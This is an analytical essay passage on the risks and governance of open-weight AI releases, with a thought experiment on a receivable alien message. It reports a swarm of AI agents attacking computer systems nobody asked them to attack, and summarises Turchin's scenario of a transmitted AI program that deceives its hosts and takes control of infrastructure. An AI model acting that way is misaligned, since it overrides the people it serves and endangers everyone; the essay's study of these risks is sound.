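A week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so much computing power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. This is direct but limited evidence that an open release can hurry a leading company. OpenAI had already said that its next model, o3-mini, would come out within weeks.

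The models of 2026 are a more serious commercial threat than R1 was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the latter from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic revenue. Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories it suspected of copying American models. According to Liu's *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (2026), K3 revived doubts about Silicon Valley's heavy spending, though analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise.

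When a model is released for anyone to download, the developers who are behind gain the most. They can match the released model at once, and their own customers can start using it. Going further takes computing power and research, which the download doesn't supply, so many developers will probably end up a few months behind the leaders. In Stafford and colleagues' model of a race, the party most tempted to gamble is one slightly too far behind to win honestly.

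Suppose a model costs 10 to train and stays in use for a year. It earns 5 a month until people can download an equally good model, then 1 a month, so the prize for winning is smaller the sooner that download becomes available.

| Months before an equal open model | Income over the year | Profit after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 26 |
| 3 | 24 | 14 |
| 0 | 12 | 2 |

Open releases shrink the prize, and if they arrived instantly there would be little reason to pay for training. If they arrive three months later, the prize is still worth having, but the company earns most of it in those three months. A company that waits six months before its next model then spends the last three earning 1 a month instead of 5, and loses 12. So an open release may make leaders invest less overall while giving each of them a stronger reason not to delay its next model.

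Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, wants to use the first effect deliberately, through a law requiring open weights for any model that a company offers to the public. Gold argues that this would slow the leading companies, whereas ordinary regulation would only protect them from competitors. The law might slow them if investors lost interest. But it would exempt models used only internally, so a leading company could keep its best model for its own research, and rivals could not tell how far it had got.

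### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Before anyone had released a model of this kind, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. In the long term, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, but he was more worried about source code, science and possibly capabilities. Sharing those could make competition so close around the arrival of advanced AI that no developer could win while using a safety method that took extra time or reduced performance.

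The short-term prediction has held up well. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on one index and cost 60% as much.

The evidence on the long-term worry is mixed. Competition is tight, but open weights do not seem to be the main reason. In Mozilla's ranking, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, so a leading company's closest rival is usually another company with a closed model. If a leader's caution depends on the gap to the next party, as in the basic race model, then an open model in fifth place does little to reduce that caution. Open models do, however, limit how long the leading companies can hold back as a group.

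Open weights also fall between Bostrom's categories, because people who download them get a capability without most of the science behind it. Releasing weights should therefore speed up research less than the full sharing he had in mind. DeepSeek's paper on R1 was closer to what worried him than the release of the model's weights was.

### The case for releasing weights

The industry letter defends open weights on grounds of safety as well as price. It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if most of an economy depends on a few of them, one failure or break-in affects everyone. With open weights, many independent researchers can look for faults. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes the same case from the history of medicine and aviation, where people could openly challenge one another's assumptions, and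 calls for a well-funded research commons that does frontier research openly.

The argument from scrutiny is good, but it works less well for model weights than for ordinary software. A programmer can read open-source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and researchers usually cannot see the training data. Releasing a corrected version also does nothing about the copies that people with bad intentions have already saved.

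The strongest argument for openness may be that it gives users more power. A company can cut off a customer from a service or raise the price, but it cannot take back a download. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. But openness spreads the use of AI more widely than the ability to create it, because training a leading model still takes enormous computing power. Users of free models also depend on a few developers continuing to release them.

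Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that open models run on, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a position statement that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that the company had never asked for a ban on them. He agreed that they strengthen competition but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

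In July some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Amodei argued that a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He was right, because a ban would have left everyone else's access to the weights unchanged, though it might have made American companies less dependent on suppliers in a rival country. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

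### Testing the worst case

A developer cannot correct a release afterwards, so it should look for danger beforehand. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before the release. They trained one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on the puzzles used in hacking competitions. Then they compared both with existing models.

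The altered versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not go far beyond what the best of those models already made possible. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

This is a much better test than checking whether the safeguards work on the day of release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result holds only if its researchers were at least as good at misusing the model as anyone who later downloads it. An attacker in 2027 will have better tools than they had.

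Comparing a new model with other open models can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If each release is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, each looks harmless, but after 15 releases the best open model is about twice as dangerous as at the start. Comparing models with a fixed danger level avoids this, and OpenAI did that too. Staying under that level would probably be much harder now, since when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, it was on a par with a closed model only two months old.

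### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model cannot supply information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about the subject. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Someone determined enough could presumably restore the knowledge with more training, but would need the right texts and some skill, and those requirements begin to look like a chokepoint.

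The main failure found was that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. The method therefore works best against people who don't know what to look for. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing a good one, so a developer who filtered out that knowledge would lose most of the model's commercial value.

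### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model to a few people, or as a service, and publish the weights only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing four sizes between February and November while it watched for misuse. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of it. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

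These failures resemble the problem with the flu papers, where every extra reader on an approved list was another possible leak. Starting with a monitored service avoids that problem because the weights stay inside the company during the trial. But the trial has to be long enough to reveal something. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights ten days after unveiling the model, and companies that expect a rival release next month have little reason to wait much longer than that.

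### Control of chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", and an Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 calls computing power the most important ingredient of leading models. Anthropic has an interest in restraining Chinese competitors, but Moonshot's rush to close subscriptions fits the claim that China lags on compute. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now backs three further bills on chips: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

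Chinese developers have gotten around the chip controls in several ways. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The US government did not close that loophole until 2023. Amodei says smuggling is rampant. He also argues that Chinese developers partly evade the controls through distillation, which lets them get within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips, though not past it.

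Chip controls restrain those who want to train a leading model or run millions of copies. They hardly affect someone who wants to run one copy for one attack, because the controls apply to countries, and a criminal in Europe or America can rent the same hardware as anyone else. The controls may even encourage open releases. If Krywko is right about Moonshot, a developer short of chips has a particular reason to publish its weights and let others do the computing.

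### Time for defenders

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare for whatever a closed model has shown to be possible. Barry puts the lag in software at six or seven months, longer than the 90 days that people who find flaws usually allow for a repair. The extra time helps owners who have staff to make repairs, as Project Glasswing showed, but it helps a volunteer with a backlog less. The letter's signatories have a fair point here, because a hospital or small project that has not been invited into a closed-model company's programme may need an open model to search its own systems for flaws.

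In biology the head start is probably too short to matter. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If a two-year vaccine programme began when the first such model was built, and an equally capable open model arrived four months later, people would be exposed for 20 months. That gap would close only if work on defences started long before the capability existed.

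### A pact that leaves some developers out

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary.

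On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman agreed within hours, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that Elon Musk did too. President Trump refused, saying China would catch up, and Beijing dismissed the warnings as fearmongering.

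Evaluators address the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's models, at least between companies that let them in. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have influence only because a government can impose serious penalties. The agreement that followed on 29 September had no such penalties behind it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that its terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

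If the leading companies kept a pact to work at half their normal speed while the developers of open models carried on as before, open models would close a three-month lead in six months. By then, the pact would have delayed the frontier by three months. In hacking, where the lead is longer, the delay could be six or seven months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", several times more than a three-month lead allows.

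This calculation is too pessimistic if open developers progress mainly by learning from the leaders, because they would then slow down too and the gap might last. It is too optimistic if the leaders' customers leave before the gap has closed. The answer depends on how much of the progress behind Kimi and GLM is independent, which nobody outside the companies that make them seems to know.

As a smaller measure, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Two months is less than the leading companies' current lead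 over open models, so open releases alone should not make an agreement to wait collapse. But Lifland thinks a two-month delay would achieve far too little, because making advanced AI safe will take many years.

According to a post from Anthropic's side of the argument, archived by The Code, the company would limit only the very best models and leave those catching up alone. This answers the charge that a pact would protect its members from competition, and it makes the pact easier to agree on. But the pact would restrain developers about to release weights only once they had caught up with the best, and even then an American rule would not bind Moonshot.

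Amodei would address open releases by requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepts that the requirement would have to be global, and thinks China might join in preventing biological weapons made with AI because they threaten China too. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which could warn of a dangerous model only after it was in use.

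## A message from space that anyone can receive

A government can regulate the developer of a downloadable AI model or persuade it to wait, but nobody could do either to a sender on a planet around another star. If the signal repeated and was strong enough, anyone with a suitable dish could record it. Deleting every copy on Earth would achieve little, because people could record the signal again when it repeated.

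No one has detected a message from space, so this case is a thought experiment. It comes closer to a pure general release than any of the real cases because nobody on Earth controls the source. Discussions of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) usually assume that astronomers would find a *beacon*, a signal that reveals only that somebody sent it. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) considers a signal that also carries information people could recover and use. States and companies would have a much stronger reason to compete over this kind of signal.

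### A program and a reason to run it

Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, describes how a message could do harm even if its sender never came near Earth:

1. A conspicuous beacon, such as a star that huge artificial structures partly hide, attracts astronomers' attention.
2. A weaker radio signal from the same place repeats a long string of ones and zeros, which recipients can arrange line by line into pictures.
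3. The pictures show electronic parts next to symbols, and the symbols then form the plan of a very simple computer.
4. The rest of the message is a program for that computer, with an inducement to run it.

Recipients would not have to build the computer, because an ordinary one could imitate it. In Turchin's scenario, the program is an AI that deceives its hosts, takes control of physical infrastructure, and eventually turns the solar system into a transmitter for the same message. To persuade recipients to run it, the senders might promise cures and energy, power over the other recipients, protection from an enemy, or access to a galactic network. Turchin accepts that such a promise could be honest.

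Turchin expects dangerous messages to be common for much the same reason that viruses are. A civilisation that ran such a program would eventually use most of its energy to send copies, while humanity uses perhaps a hundred-millionth of its resources to send messages into space. Turchin estimates that a captured civilisation would send about ten million times as much as a healthy one, so a single captured civilisation among ten million healthy ones would account for half of all signals. This shows how a rare kind of sender could dominate the signals, but not that one has ever existed. The process also needs a steady supply of victims that have radio telescopes but not yet powerful AI, and Turchin thinks civilisations may stay at that stage for only a few decades.

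The program must also be small enough to send, and the sender must be close enough to signal but too far away to travel. A civilisation that could travel at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after its message, so it would have little need to send one. Turchin has in mind a program of roughly a gigabyte. At the scenario's rate of 100 bits a second, a gigabyte would take about two and a half years to receive. A terabyte, the size of a large present-day AI model, would take about 2,500 years. Unless the data rate was much higher, the program would have to be far more compact than today's leading models and learn most of what it needed after somebody started it.

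Turchin calls the necessary combinations of conditions "not very probable" and accepts that people may consider the risk minor. The argument for taking it seriously is that the result could be human extinction.

### Could anyone read it?

In *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) doubt that people could understand a message at all. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a short message that they hoped any intelligent reader could follow, but the consensus now is that even other humans would find it too obscure. Nobody has translated dolphin communication, even though dolphins are distantly related to us and researchers can study them closely.

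An art project called A Sign in Space simulated the problem in May 2023, when a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a mock alien message that three radio observatories received. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio data within 10 days. Nobody decoded it until June 2024, when a father and daughter in the United States found a picture of five amino acids, which are components of living things. People still disagreed about what the picture meant. Daniela de Paulis, the artist behind the project, told KVIA that with a real message people "might never be able to really agree on an exact meaning."

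A real message would probably be harder to decode, since humans designed this one for other humans. It would also attract far more people and computing power. Garrett thinks AI might make decoding easier than scholars have often supposed, but warns that a system trained on human languages and images could produce a fluent reading that the signal does not support. A false reading could start a race as easily as a true one. Garrett notes that a highly compressed message can look just like random noise, so people might store it for years without recognizing it.

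Running a program may take less understanding than reading a text. Turchin thinks it implausible that a signal could infect computers on Earth directly, because a sender that had never seen human software could not guess how it worked. A message avoids this problem if it also describes a computer that can run its program. The simplest computers that can run any program need only a handful of commands, and Turchin argues that a recipient would recognise them easily. If so, people could start the program long before they understood what it did.

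The rehearsal also suggests that reading a message may be hard to separate from running it. DePaulis recounts that the successful pair used the message as the starting pattern for a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that repeatedly change according to fixed rules. IFLScience reports that a picture appeared after 6,625 transformations. This computation was harmless, but the solvers had to run it before they could see what the message contained.

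### Curiosity and fear

Turchin gives curiosity and fear of rivals as separate reasons why somebody would run a program that most people considered dangerous. If tens of thousands of people had it, somebody would probably try it even without an inducement. If each of 10,000 holders has a 0.1% chance of running it, at least one almost certainly will.

Fear of rivals can have the same result with only two recipients. Turchin imagines that one country is known to have received a message from the Andromeda galaxy, and other countries rush to build their own telescopes. The first country swears not to run the program in the message and begs the others not to run it either, but they cannot tell whether it is keeping its word.

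Suppose two states have the program, and each values the present situation at 10. There is a 50% chance that the program is hostile, in which case both states get 0 if either runs it. If it is friendly, a state that runs it alone gets 12 and its rival gets 4, but if both run it, each gets 8. The table shows one state's average result, using these invented values.

| | Rival holds back | Rival runs it |
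|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 2 |
| State runs it | 6 | 4 |

Both states do best if neither runs the program, but each will run it if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do so. Holding back cannot save a state whose rival has already started a hostile program, so the danger is a reason to hold back only if the state thinks its rival may do the same. If the program were 90% likely to be hostile, a state would hold back unless it thought its rival was more than about 96% likely to run it. Good evidence of danger would therefore help a great deal, provided each state knew that the other had seen it and believed it.

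Curiosity and fear also need different remedies. Cutting the number of holders from 10,000 to 10 would reduce the chance that someone runs the program out of curiosity to about 1%, but two governments among those ten could still frighten each other into running it. Inspecting each other's computers might reassure the governments, but it would not stop a hobbyist.

Turchin also describes a case where running the program could be rational. If humanity had only a 1% chance of survival without help, a program with an even chance of saving or destroying it would make survival 50 times as likely. Someone who put humanity's chances at 90% would need to be more than 90% sure that the program was friendly. The person who decides for everyone might therefore be whoever is most pessimistic about the future, even if they don't particularly trust the sender.

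### Secrecy, bans and jamming

Turchin would change the rules that SETI researchers follow. Only the discoverers and a small group of trustees would know where the signal came from, and they would keep its content off internet-connected computers. But confirming a discovery means telling other observatories where to look. Once the direction and frequency leaked, a private dish one to three metres across might be enough to record a strong signal. Garrett describes an earlier case in which news of a candidate signal called blc1 reached the press while researchers were still analysing it. The signal turned out to be radio interference. Turchin compares knowing that a message has been received to knowing that an atomic bomb is possible, since either would set other people looking.

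Turchin would also forbid anyone to follow a message's instructions or run a program it contained. Responsible laboratories would probably obey, which would help while few others had the message. But a small program running on a private computer looks like any other, so nobody could check whether everyone else was obeying. If decoding the message required computation, even a careful laboratory might break the rule without knowing it.

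If the message proved dangerous, Turchin suggests an international ban on downloading it again and a satellite to jam the signal. The jamming would have to cover every place where a dish could pick up the signal. It would also reveal the message's frequency, and it would not affect copies people had already made. Turchin would also outlaw instruments able to receive the message. But Wright and colleagues point out that many ordinary satellite dishes could receive it, and that using them this way would look just like normal astronomy or communications.

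Turchin thinks the safest course would be to postpone the search until humanity has built a powerful AI that could examine messages for danger. Alexander Panov, whom Turchin consulted, thought postponement would fail and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin concedes that humanity's AI might fall victim to a much older one.

A more modest proposal is for a committee to check a confirmed message for signs of danger before releasing it. The committee could seal the message for a few decades before considering it again. The argument for this is that publication is irreversible. Even if its members could not work out what a program did, they might recognise it as a program and give governments time to discuss it.

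A review works only while the committee holds the only copies of the message. If the signal is strong and repeats, others can record it as soon as they know where to point a dish, possibly before anyone has confirmed the discovery. The committee would have more control over a method of decoding. If everyone had the raw data but only one team could read it, that team could still withhold the method.

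### A state that wants the message to itself

Turchin worries mainly that too many people would have the message, while Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan of the University of Texas at Austin worry that one state would try to keep it from everyone else. As Wisian (2020) summarises their argument in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, communicating with a distant civilisation would require large installations and specialised staff, and there might be only a dozen suitable sites in the world. Wisian, a retired US Air Force general, notes that American and coalition forces had more critical sites than that to attack in Iraq. A great power that expected revolutionary technology from the contact might therefore think it could protect its own access and destroy its rivals'. Wisian calls the possible result the first "information-driven world war".

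Wisian suggests binding treaties, which he admits are a long shot, and observatories under shared international command. Partner countries would receive data through a link no one could interrupt. According to Wright and colleagues, Wisian and Traphagan also wanted radio observatories to adopt security measures like those at nuclear power plants.

Wright and colleagues reply that a monopoly would require at least nine conditions. For example, the signal would have to be strong enough to carry a lot of information but too weak for any but the largest telescopes to read. It would also have to contain physics that was new to humanity but simple enough to use quickly. They do not estimate the chances, but if each condition were 80% likely and independent of the rest, the chance of all nine holding would be about 13%.

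Their strongest argument is that recording a known signal takes simpler equipment than searching for one. Big radio telescopes are expensive partly because they can search in many directions and at many frequencies. Once astronomers know a signal's direction and frequency, they need only a narrowband receiver and a dish that points at one part of the sky. Wright and colleagues estimate the cost at between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. Distance also makes it harder to monopolize a conversation, because rivals would have plenty of time to build their own equipment before a reply arrived. A reply would take at least eight years from even the nearest star, and four centuries or more from most stars that SETI researchers observe, which are at least 200 light-years away.

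Guards could make matters worse. If an observatory suddenly put up fences and stopped sharing its data, other governments might conclude that it had found something and start the spying that the guards were supposed to prevent. Wright and colleagues would rather have observatories publish raw data as soon as possible and exchange staff with other countries. Outsiders could then notice a gap in the data, as Flerov noticed the missing fission papers.

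In "Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program", Wright, Haramia and Swiney argue that no state could monopolise a strong, repeating signal, and they are probably right. But they agree with Wisian and Traphagan that a government could start a conflict because it wrongly believed it could monopolise one. Publishing the data can correct that belief only if the government trusts that the data are complete.

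### Receiving it is not the same as using it

Garrett points out that states could still compete to be the first to decode and apply a message that all of them had received. Large companies could compete too, since some have AI, computing power and networks of ground stations, and none would have to disclose what it found. Releasing the signal to everyone could therefore lead to a secret race to understand it.

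Wright and colleagues question how much anyone would gain from winning. They compare the recipients to medieval scholars given a textbook on nuclear weapons, who could not have understood it or built anything from it. If a country was advanced enough to exploit a message quickly, its rivals probably would be too, so its advantage would be brief. Wright and colleagues allow for exceptions such as fusion and advanced AI. The program in Turchin's scenario is the most troubling exception, because recipients could run it on their existing computers without understanding the science behind it.

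Whether Turchin's worry or that of Wisian and Traphagan is the more relevant depends mainly on four features of the signal.

| Feature | A monopoly is easier if | A general release is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Only the largest telescopes can read it | A small dish can read it |
| Repetition | It arrives once, while one observatory is watching | It repeats for years |
| Source of its value | People must converse with the sender | Everything useful is in the message |
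| Means of using it | It requires rare equipment or skills | An ordinary computer can run it |

Turchin's scenario has all the features in the right-hand column, so one state would have little to seize. A weak signal that arrived only once could have a sole holder, but that holder would struggle to prove to itself or anyone else that the signal was real. No one has detected a message, so there is no evidence about which column is more realistic.

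### The declaration of June 2026

The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a non-governmental organisation, first adopted principles for handling a detection in 1989. The press release *The International Academy of Astronautics Adopts Updated Declaration of Principles* (2026) describes the latest version as the first major overhaul in more than 15 years. More than 350 researchers and practitioners took part, and Garrett led the group that prepared it.

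Under the IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), discoverers should first try to confirm a signal with the help of other observatories. They have no duty to disclose this work until they have confirmed the discovery, but should then promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. Their report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content", and they should share all evidence, methods and code with scientists around the world. The declaration also calls for international agreement to protect the signal's frequencies, whereas Turchin would jam them.

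The rule on replying is much stricter. Researchers should not reply until there have been international consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to answer and what to say.

The declaration does not restrict what people do with a message they have received. A researcher could follow every principle, publish an alien program in full, and run it the same evening. A hostile program might do harm on the day somebody ran it, whereas a reply to a star 200 light-years away would take two centuries to arrive.

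The academy plans to add more detailed guidelines and set up a permanent committee to advise after a detection. Garrett wants the guidelines to cover messages that contain usable information, and asks whether confirming a signal and deciding how to handle its content should be separate decisions. But Garrett proposes no limits on using that information, and thinks secrecy would be riskier than disclosure.

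Any such guidelines would be voluntary, like the declaration itself. Scientists could choose to follow them, but a government that considered the signal a matter of national security, or a company that considered it a commercial asset, could ignore them.
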